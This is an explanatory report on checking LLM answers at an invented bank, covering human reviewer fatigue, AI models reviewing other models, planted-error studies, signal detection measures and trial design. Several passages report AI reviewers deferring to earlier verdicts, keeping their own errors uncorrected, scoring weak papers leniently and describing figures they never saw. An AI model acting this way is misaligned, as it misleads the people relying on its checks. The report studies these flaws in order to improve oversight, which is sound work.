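A review desk could follow both pieces of advice by keeping some reviewers permanently and rotating the rest. Suppose two of its four reviewers are permanent and two come from other teams for six months each. If a newcomer needs a month to learn the job, the bank loses a sixth of that person's time to training but gains someone who was recently doing the work under review.

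### Fatigue and fading skills

Reviewing can be dull because most answers are right. If one answer in 50 is wrong and a reviewer checks six a day, she will see no errors on almost nine days in ten. She has about a three in ten chance of going two working weeks without seeing one. By then she may be reading to confirm that the answers are right.

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Checking answers is more varied than watching a pointer, so the effect may be smaller. A bank could still reasonably limit long sessions and mix reviews with other work. It could also add known errors to the answers so that reviewers occasionally find something.

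Expertise may fade more slowly, and its loss may be harder to notice. A reviewer who used to trace software components by hand remembers where records tend to be wrong. After she has spent three years reading an LLM's answers, that knowledge may be out of date, and a new reviewer may never have acquired it. Some evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

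The bank could have its reviewers spend one week in five answering questions themselves, without the model. That would cut a reviewer's capacity from 120 answers a month to 96. Bringing in analysts from other teams reduces capacity less, but it works only while those analysts still do some of the work by hand. If they all start from the LLM's answer, they will be just as out of practice when they come to review, so the bank would have to reserve some questions for people to answer unaided.

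## AI models as reviewers

A reviewer who can check 120 answers a month cannot keep up with an LLM, so organisations are starting to use models for the checking too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) paid about 30 cents for a leading model to review a psychology paper. A model's review is worthwhile only if it catches errors that the first model and its user missed, so the reviewing model must not share the first model's weaknesses.

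### What each arrangement makes independent

The easiest arrangement is for the analyst to paste the answer into a new conversation with the same model and ask for a review. In the original conversation, the model is more likely to keep supporting the answer because the answer and the reasoning for it are already there. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites research on 14 models that often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it came from outside. The average rate of such failures was 64.5 per cent.

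Using a different model as the reviewer, preferably one from another developer, is meant to make the reviewer's knowledge and habits independent of those of the model it reviews. If one model has learned something false about a software package, the other may not have.

Instructing a model to act as a critic means asking it to look for faults, for instance by recalculating every total. This is meant to counter the model's tendency to agree with the user, but it gives the model no new knowledge.

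With pooling, several models review the same output and the organisation collects every fault any of them reports. Each model should work without seeing the others' conclusions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot in which models that could see earlier verdicts simply agreed with them.

None of these arrangements gives the reviewing model new evidence, so even a panel of ten models could miss the invented bank's error unless one of them searched the server inventory.

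### Testing a fresh session

Song tested fresh sessions on 30 pieces of work in Korean, a mix of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces, planted five errors in each and did all the reviews. The five errors were a false fact, an internal contradiction, something unsuited to the setting where people would use the piece, something a reader could misinterpret, and an omission.

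The model reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the share of findings that matched a planted error, so it is high only when both are high. Song calculated F1 for each piece and then averaged the scores.

| Review | Hit rate | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
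| Original conversation, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New conversation, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the original conversation. It did not do significantly better than asking the model to check its work once in that conversation, and its hit rate was slightly lower. The results therefore support using a fresh session for anyone who wants a second look.

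The first version of the paper made a stronger claim based on the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2 per cent. The next two runs produced 25.0 and 23.7 per cent. Song later excluded one run of the ordinary self-review because 92 per cent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results files. With that run included, the fresh session would have beaten all three alternatives. The fresh sessions also produced reviews in English, while the original conversations produced them in Korean, which complicates the comparison.

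Errors about the setting were the hardest to catch. The fresh session found 13 per cent of them and the first review in the original conversation found 18 per cent, compared with 48 and 50 per cent of factual errors. The two conditions were within six points of each other on every type of error, and Song did not test whether those differences could be chance, so the gap does not establish that a fresh session loses useful context. The low rates in both conditions are more worrying than the gap for the bank, whose wrong answer fitted the list but not the actual servers.

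Song also used fresh sessions to check a draft of the paper. The first found 15 errors, including figures in the summary that did not match the tables. A later session, asked to focus on the references, found invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 entries. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a narrow instruction can expose errors that a general review misses.

### Adding a different model

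In the follow-up study, Song gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64.

The gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cheapest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower hit rate than Claude despite coming from another developer. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that any second model will be good enough.

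The best choice may also depend on the material. Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code, with an F1 of 40.7 per cent against 37.2, but much lower on tutorials, with 24.5 against 42.1. Song did not test these differences for significance either.

Different training also causes false alarms. Of 1,995 findings by the outside models that matched no planted error, Song attributed 187 to the reviewer's own training. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that some feature or tool did not exist. A bank could expect the same problem with its in-house software, which no outside model would have seen in training.

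### Planted errors in scientific papers

Most of the larger tests use scientific papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and through two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. Litvak mentions that researchers at the University of Chicago planted errors in papers from eight other subject areas, and their best system caught 71.6 per cent of them.

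The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reader should ask whether the researchers had tried several analyses and published only the most favourable, but no system flagged this possibility.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the pooled result may look better than it is. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors. The 11 systems in his main table made 3,641 comments in total, about 364 per paper. Many were probably duplicates, and others may have identified real faults in the original papers, but someone would have to read them all to find out.

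His figures also depend on how hard he made the errors to catch. The models caught nearly all of his first set, so he replaced those errors with subtler ones, partly by deleting text. A score of 71 therefore measures performance on errors he had made difficult for models, and a real organisation's errors could be easier or harder to catch.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms. They chose 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all released after the models' training ended, and planted 357 errors in general content, mathematics, figures and citations. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Each paper had three altered copies and one unaltered copy. Models from three developers judged whether each review had found the planted errors, but a person checked these judgements for only one paper.

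The 12 reviewing systems found between 1.1 and 70.6 per cent of the errors in astrophysics, and between 1.7 and 81.1 per cent in machine learning. Two small models that other researchers had trained for reviewing did worst. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, did best in astrophysics, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best in machine learning.

On the unaltered copies, fewer than 10 per cent of most systems' flags were false positives. This rate doesn't measure how many sound papers received at least one false objection. The rate was much higher for flags about mathematics. The judges considered 30 per cent of the leading systems' mathematical flags in astrophysics to be false, and 67 per cent in machine learning.

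Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, obtained much lower hit rates. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and tested two openly available models. The models found 12.1 per cent of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2 per cent when told to cross-check the claims. When models received only the text, about half of their reviews also described figures they had not seen, so a model's review can contain confident errors of its own.

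The audit also tested whether the models deferred to famous institutions, as human reviewers sometimes do. Alharbi showed them the same papers with no author names, with prestigious affiliations and with obscure invented ones. Neither the scores nor the hit rates changed noticeably. This slightly favours using models inside a company, where a junior reviewer may hesitate to criticise a director. However, the models were lenient with every group of papers, giving average scores of 7.0 to 8.1 out of ten, even to clear rejections that people had scored at 3.4.

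| Study | Material | Planted errors | Lowest and highest share found | False alarms measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts | 150 | 20% and 40% | Partly |
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 100 | 30% and 71% | No |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 astrophysics papers | 177 | 1% and 71% | Yes |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 machine-learning papers | 180 | 2% and 81% | Yes |
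| Alharbi | 55 conference submissions | 145 | 6% and 25% | No |

These rates are for single systems or single reviews, and the studies used different errors, models and scoring rules, so the bank cannot derive a typical hit rate from them to apply to its own answers.

### Instructions and enforced checks

Much of the variation between models depended on the instructions. Given a one-sentence request to referee an astrophysics paper, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues had planted, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's score to 37.3 per cent but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

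The clearest comparison involved Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run calculations and open files. It found 28.8 per cent of the astrophysics errors with the short request and 61.0 per cent with the detailed instructions. It only read each paper and wrote a report when given the short request, but it wrote and ran 21 substantial scripts to check the papers' figures when given the detailed instructions.

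Even then, it never opened the cited papers, although it had access to them. Skepthical's design forces it to retrieve and read cited papers, and it found 46.7 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7 per cent. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned that literature well.

No public model contains information about what is on the bank's servers, so the bank's questions are more like the astrophysics citations. Just allowing the reviewing model to search the inventory might achieve nothing, so the bank should require the search and keep the result with the review.

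A log of evidence helps a person check an AI model's review, but the log also needs checking. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents an AI reviewer that must link every criticism to a log entry. In an audit, the log supported 98.3 per cent of the points in its reviews, but only 87.2 per cent of the cited entries accurately reflected the paper under review, so about one in eight could mislead someone relying on them. In a separate test, the reviewer found 27 per cent of planted logical errors, compared with 21 per cent for the best alternative.

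### When models share a blind spot

Models train on much of the same text and may learn the same false claims from it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors in the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice.

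Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. An organisation that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones should see fewer errors, but the new models may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because a false answer counted as correct when both models gave it.

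Majority voting does not solve the problem of errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

However, at least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. If the best model was among the 15, at least one other model correctly answered about five-sixths of the questions the best model got wrong. Disagreement between models could therefore alert the bank to a possible error, provided somebody investigates it instead of accepting the majority answer. With 15 models, there would be many disagreements to investigate.

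*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Asking all three models for a sales forecast would add much less information than asking three people, though each person might be less accurate.

Some pairs of models make the same mistakes far less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored four pairs on how often they gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions, and the scores ranged from 0.465 to 0.021. Testing pairs on the organisation's own questions therefore seems a better way to choose a reviewing model than picking a different brand.

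This seems to conflict with the planted-error studies, in which models often found different errors. Litvak calls them surprisingly uncorrelated, and for two of the best systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, whether one caught an error in a citation or figure was almost unrelated to whether the other did. The results probably differ because the tasks do. One model may miss a planted error because it never checked that sentence, while another may happen to check it. A multiple-choice question directs every model to the same point, so a shared false belief has more effect.

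Errors that models make themselves may be closer to the second case. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can catch random errors very well yet miss those its own generator tends to make, because whatever made an error seem plausible to the generator also affects the checker. *HALLMARK* (2026) offers some support for this theoretical argument. It tested models on references, some of them invented. In one comparison, all three models had the most trouble with entries that an LLM had written. Two models missed the same 30 invented references, which a search of a publication database might have exposed.

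Pooled hit rates on planted errors may therefore overstate how well a model reviews real outputs. If the bank wants to know how well a second model checks its LLM, its test should include mistakes the LLM has actually made.

### A model as devil's advocate

A model can also challenge a group of people instead of checking a document. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, in which members had to share their private clues to find the best candidate for an academic job.

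In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing which candidate was best. After each message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate, and it sent a message if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. The reasons to play devil's advocate were strongest when people agreed quickly and nobody objected. In some groups everyone saw the same messages from GPT-5, while in others each person received private ones.

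All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of groups with the model and 32.6 per cent of those without it. The result was identical for shared and private messages. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from devil's advocacy, because the groups with the model also received summaries and prompts.

In some groups, the model may have helped mainly by getting a last member to agree rather than by improving the group's reasoning. A group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous. Those that received private messages did not reveal significantly more private information about the best candidate than groups without the model.

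An earlier, larger experiment was less encouraging. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups with 1,475 members in total had to choose a city for a sporting event. GPT-4o got the groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved their decisions. The later experiment's better result could be due to the newer model, the devil's advocacy or the different task.

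A model's objection may help junior staff feel less alone in disagreeing. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said of an LLM devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought it wasn't worth the effort if the decision stayed the same. None of these experiments compared the model with a colleague who sincerely disagreed, so they cannot show whether people discount it as they discounted the human devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments.

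### Replacing reviewers or helping them

The case for replacing human reviewers is stronger than the models' missed errors suggest, because people miss errors too. Litvak, Song, Alharbi and Zubeldia and colleagues did not ask people to find the same planted errors, so a model that catches 71 out of 100 might be worse than a careful expert or much better than a tired one. Models also cost little, and for many outputs the realistic alternative is no review.

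The results for scientific papers probably overstate what a model would catch at the bank if it had only the answer to read. A scientific paper contains much of the evidence of its own errors, such as a table that contradicts the summary, so a model can often find them by reading closely. The evidence against a business answer is usually outside the answer itself. Models also did badly on omissions and on errors about the setting, and a reviewing model from the same family as the one that wrote the answer may accept the same false claim.

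In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue that models should assist reviewers by doing the slow work of cross-checking, while people keep the final judgement. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers and found that reviewing systems missed more of those that were further from a paper's main claims. Focusing on the main claims is sensible for a referee, but a minor detail such as the contents of a package can decide whether a business answer is right.

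Suppose the bank has 2,000 routine answers a month that nobody reviews, and 40 are wrong. A model flags half of the wrong ones and 4 per cent of the right ones, so a human reviewer receives 20 real errors and 78 false alarms. She can check all 98 within her monthly limit of 120. If she had picked 98 answers at random, she would have found about two errors. The rates are invented, but a model that misses many errors can still help her find more of them with the same number of checks.

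The other 20 errors would remain in the answers that the model passed, and staff might trust those answers more because the model had checked them. Breast-screening readers in Britain found fewer cancers when the AI had missed them, which shows how serious this could be. The reviewer should therefore use some of her remaining time to check a random sample of unflagged answers.

Replacing human reviewers is most reasonable when a record can settle the question, such as whether a cited document exists, a total adds up or a file is on a server. Ordinary software can do many of these checks without an LLM, and does them the same way every time. When the answer depends on judgement or on facts nobody has written down, a model can suggest what to investigate, but a person still has to find the evidence and decide whether to hold back the answer.

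## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Whether people or models do the reviewing, an organisation needs to know what share of the errors they catch, which it can't work out from the number of findings alone. Suppose the invented bank's review desk reports 12 findings in a month. If the outputs it reviewed contained 20 errors, it caught 60 per cent, but if they contained 120, it caught only 10 per cent. A fall to six findings the next month could mean that the model had improved or that the reviewers had become careless.

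### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and precision

The bank needs to know a reviewer's false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that she flags, as well as her hit rate. An engineer who receives one of her flags wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is measured by precision, the share of her flags that are right, which depends on how many of the outputs she reviewed were wrong.

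In this invented example, the bank's desk reviews 10,000 outputs with a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. At first 2 per cent of the outputs are wrong, but after the bank switches to a better model, only 0.2 per cent are.

| | 2% of outputs wrong | 0.2% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 12 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 8 |
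| False alarms | 490 | 499 |
| Precision | about 20% | about 2% |

The desk performs equally well in both columns. Precision falls sharply because there are far fewer errors to find, while the correct outputs that produce false alarms are as common as before. The total number of flags falls only from 610 to 511, so a manager who watched that figure would hardly notice the 90% drop in errors.

If each flag takes an hour to settle, the bank spends about five hours per error caught with the first model and 43 hours with the second. At £60 an hour, 43 hours cost about £2,600, which is worth paying to prevent a £500,000 loss but not a £50 mistake in a meeting summary. As models improve, reviewing everything becomes harder to justify, though reviewing the most dangerous outputs may still be worthwhile.

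The desk would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent to restore 20 per cent precision with the same hit rate. The best way is probably to check each suspicion against outside evidence before reporting it, as the reviewer did when she searched the server inventory. The reviewer then spends time ruling out mistaken suspicions so that the engineers don't have to.

### Skill and readiness to object

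A reviewer can raise her hit rate without getting any better at her job, simply by flagging more outputs. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well she tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and her criterion is how much evidence she wants before she objects. The formula for sensitivity is:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. For the bank's desk, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d' is about 1.9. Someone who flagged outputs at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d' of zero.

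The criterion is minus half the sum of the same two z-values, which comes to about 0.7 for the desk. A positive figure means reviewers are reluctant to object. Three reviewers with the same d' but different criteria would get very different results from 10,000 outputs of which 200 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
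| Reluctant to object | 33% | 1% | 66 | 98 | 40% |
| The bank's desk | 60% | 5% | 120 | 490 | 20% |
| Quick to object | 85% | 20% | 170 | 1,960 | 8% |

A bank that rewarded hit rates alone would favour the third reviewer, although she is no better than the others at recognising an error.

The formula assumes that how suspicious an output looks follows a bell curve, with the same width for correct and wrong outputs. This is only roughly true when the errors are a mixture of invented citations and missing facts. The formula also cannot be used when either rate is 0 or 100 per cent, because z is then infinite. A common correction replaces a count of zero with 0.5, so a reviewer with no false alarms in 200 correct outputs gets a false-alarm rate of 0.25 per cent.

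### Planting known errors

The bank can measure the desk's hit rate by planting known errors, called seeded errors, in the material under review and counting how many the reviewers find.

If reviewers find 30 out of 50 planted errors, their hit rate is 60 per cent. With so few errors, luck matters a good deal, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 46 to 72 per cent. Finding 34 the next time would therefore be weak evidence of improvement. If reviewers found 120 out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 53 to 67 per cent. Fifty planted errors would take up more than two-fifths of one reviewer's 120 answers a month, so the bank would have to spread them over many months or several reviewers.

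Alharbi's test of AI reviewers is a useful model for measuring this. Alharbi planted an error in each paper, left in evidence that contradicted it, made sure that a reviewer could detect the error, and scored the reviews against a fixed answer key. A review got credit only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong. One of the two models under test, Pixtral-Large, also did the scoring. A person who rechecked 63 of its decisions agreed with 92 per cent of them, but a scorer that is not under test would be safer. At the bank, some of the contradicting evidence should be outside the output, as it usually is in real cases.

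The score reflects everyday performance only if the planted errors resemble real ones in kind and frequency. Litvak calls this the most important limitation of his test. Suppose the bank's 50 planted errors were 25 invented citations, of which the reviewers found 24, and 25 missing facts, of which they found six. Their score is still 60 per cent. But if four-fifths of the bank's real errors are missing facts, the reviewers would catch only about 38 per cent of real errors.

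Giving reviewers the LLM's past mistakes, with the details changed, would help test whether they catch errors, but these are all mistakes that somebody noticed. To find the mistakes nobody noticed, specialists would have to redo a random sample of outputs from the original records. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, a sample of 500 should contain about ten errors.

Planted errors must never reach anyone who might act on them. The bank could plant them in copies of old tickets whose faults it has repaired. Someone outside the desk would keep a list of these copies, and the ticketing software would block their release even if the reviewer approved them. The bank would also have to keep the copies out of any collection of past answers that the LLM can search, or the LLM might repeat a planted error to another analyst.

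### What airports have learned from testing

For years, airports have used threat image projection software to test whether security officers catch planted threats. The software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and, when an officer spots it, displays a message that it was a test. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who miss too many of these pictures must retrain and pass an exam before they return to screening.

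In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where officers detected 88 per cent of these images. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. About 34 per cent contained a threat in an impossible position or an implausible scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for images where the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, and 8 per cent for those where it had used a bag.

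An officer who recognises the software's mistakes can score well without being good at finding weapons. The ratings may exaggerate this problem, because the researchers first spent an hour teaching the officers what to look for. Even after that training, only 14 per cent of the images looked artificial overall. Still, the 88 per cent hit rate may overstate how many real weapons the officers would find.

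Undercover tests have produced far worse results. According to Good Morning America, American screeners failed to stop government testers carrying weapons or explosives 95 per cent of the time in a round reported in 2015, and roughly 80 per cent of the time in 2017. These figures come from unnamed sources, because the government classifies the results. The public summary of the later round, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), confirms weaknesses in both the screeners' performance and their equipment.

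Good Morning America reported that John Pistole, then head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), called these testers "super terrorists" in 2013 because they knew exactly how the checkpoints worked. The European officers and the American screeners faced different threats in different systems, so both sets of results could be accurate. But a hit rate means little without a description of the errors used in the test, and the bank should report separate rates for easy and subtle errors.

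Secrecy affects the results too. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests run by TSA headquarters staff with the same kind of tests run by TSA staff at the airports, using about 15,600 results from 2017 and early 2018. At passenger checkpoints, the local testers recorded higher detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable results. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests was standing at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said staff often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag.

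A separate TSA office ran its tests more carefully. It told the airport's security director about each test just before it began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, before word could spread. It also chose airports at random and decided in advance which results to exclude. At the bank, someone outside the desk should plant the errors, vary their style and keep the timing secret even from the head of the desk.

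Reviewers should know that the bank plants errors, but not when. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, told their participants about the planted targets because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. The bank should also use the first results for training and for judging the desk as a whole, because a reviewer who fears losing her job over one missed error has good reason to flag everything. Reviewers may not mind the tests. Baggage screeners in one study said that projected images made their work more engaging.

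The results also have to reach somebody who can act on them. GAO found that TSA had not formally resolved any of the nine vulnerabilities its testers had submitted since 2015, and had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work on one. In March 2026 CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding from newer tests to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership.

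### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

Planting errors measures how well reviewers catch artificial ones. The bank can estimate how many real errors remain by having two people review the same outputs separately and comparing the errors they find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60 per cent. If she also found 60 per cent of all the errors, her 24 finds imply a total of 40. As a formula:

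estimated errors = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) ÷ finds in common = (30 × 24) ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain. The bank should first confirm that each reported error is real, because false alarms raised by only one reviewer would inflate the estimate.

The method assumes that errors one reviewer misses are no harder for the second to find than any others. Expecting a second reviewer to greatly reduce misses relies on the same assumption. If two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss exactly the same errors, adding the second reviewer leaves the figure at 40 per cent.

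Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. Say there are 100 errors, and neither reviewer can find 25 of them because both rely on the bank's incomplete software list. Each reviewer finds 60 of the other 75, with 48 in common. Each has missed 40 per cent of the errors, as before, but together they have missed 28. The formula gives a total of 75, so the bank would believe only three errors remained. It should treat the estimate as a minimum and give the two reviewers different sources of evidence.

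People seem to share blind spots. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which a second person tended to miss the same targets in an image as the first. Other experiments on double reading have had better results. The kind of error may partly explain the difference. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but more often miss the same ones when targets are hard to see. If so, a second reviewer would help most with slips of attention and least with subtle errors.

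### What happens when errors become rare

As models improve, reviewers may go for weeks without seeing an error, and people who rarely find what they are looking for tend to miss it more often. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment on this, in which people searched for targets such as weapons in baggage. When the share of searches with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets they missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent.

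*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

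Some reluctance to report faint suspicions is reasonable when one output in 500 is wrong, because most of those suspicions are mistaken and ignoring them saves colleagues time. But a reviewer may apply the same standard to the payment servers, where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes much of people's tendency to miss rare targets to their thoughts drifting from the task, and suggests that they searched more slowly when this happened. If reviewers behave similarly, the bank can't treat a long review as proof that the reviewer was paying attention.

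Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how strongly the effect influenced them, despite the professionals' practice. Training can still help people recognise what they are looking at. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of safe item and became better at simulated screening. People who review AI outputs could similarly study sound answers, though this might not make them more willing to object.

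In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, people who learned the result of every search became more reluctant to report a target than people who got no feedback. When targets are rare, people hear after nearly every search that there was nothing to find. Giving no feedback can also cause problems. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they began to broaden a category as its members became rare. A reviewer who gets no feedback might similarly start reporting trivial faults as serious errors.

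Planted targets have worked better than most remedies for missing rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in one display in ten. Fifty extra displays with feedback made the students better at finding the ordinary targets, without noticeably more false alarms. Grouping the extra displays together or scattering them through the task made little difference.

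The benefit was narrow, though. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, people got better at finding only that kind. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target the researchers had planted most often, which may explain the result. If the bank planted only invented citations, its reviewers might check citations more carefully but miss just as many omissions. In a fourth experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback, but feedback seemed to extend the benefit to the less common kind.

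Chen and Howe obtained a less encouraging result when they compared planted targets with double reading at the same workload. In one condition, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the searchers used the time saved to search extra images that all had a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4 to 44 per cent. With shapes designed to look like tumours, the planted targets raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and sensitivity was about the same. The study had only seven pairs of searchers, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

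Searching for a shape takes seconds and little reasoning, so these results may not fully apply to written analysis. The bank can test them on its own staff by comparing hit rates in months with few planted errors and months with many.

### A trial of a dedicated desk

A bank could measure its desk's hit rate precisely and still not know whether ordinary checking would have caught the same errors. It could find out by running a randomised trial, in which the ticketing software assigns each answer at random to one of three groups after an analyst submits it.

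| Group | Who checks the answer | Instruction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checking | The analyst's manager | Approve or reject it | As usual, perhaps 5 minutes |
| Ordinary checking with more time | A colleague who knows the subject | Check it | Up to 60 minutes |
| Review desk | A trained reviewer | Try to show that it is wrong | Up to 60 minutes |

The desk might do better only because it spent an hour on each answer. Without the middle group, the bank would wrongly credit that result to the reviewers' role and training. People in the second and third groups should have access to the same records.

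The main result would be the share of planted errors that somebody stopped before release. If the colleagues with more time catch 40 per cent and the desk catches 60 per cent, about 100 planted errors in each group would give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number needed should be higher, because answers checked by the same person are not independent. The trial would also need many reviewers, preferably from several firms, so that one unusually good or careless reviewer could not decide the result.

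The planted errors should also be rare. Planting 100 of them in 5,000 outputs would raise the error rate from 2 to about 4 per cent. If each reviewer checks 120 outputs a month, this would occupy three and a half reviewers for a year. Planting the same 100 errors in 1,000 outputs would take a fifth of the reviewing time, but about 12 per cent of the outputs would be wrong, and the reviewers would probably object more readily than they do in normal work.

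Specialists who did not know which group an output came from would also rework 1,000 released outputs from each group. At the same hit rates, they should find about 12 real errors in the colleagues' group and 8 in the desk's, too few to settle the question alone. But the specialists could check whether the real errors resembled the planted ones, and adjust the main result if not.

The organisers should publish their definition of a catch and their rules for excluding outputs before the trial starts. They should also record false alarms, hours and delays. If the desk catches clearly more errors than the colleagues given the same time, and its d' is also higher, the bank has good reason to keep it. If the desk catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, and its d' is the same, its reviewers are only more willing to object, and the bank could get the same effect by telling ordinary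 checkers to flag more. If the colleagues do as well as the desk, the bank should give its existing staff more time to check.
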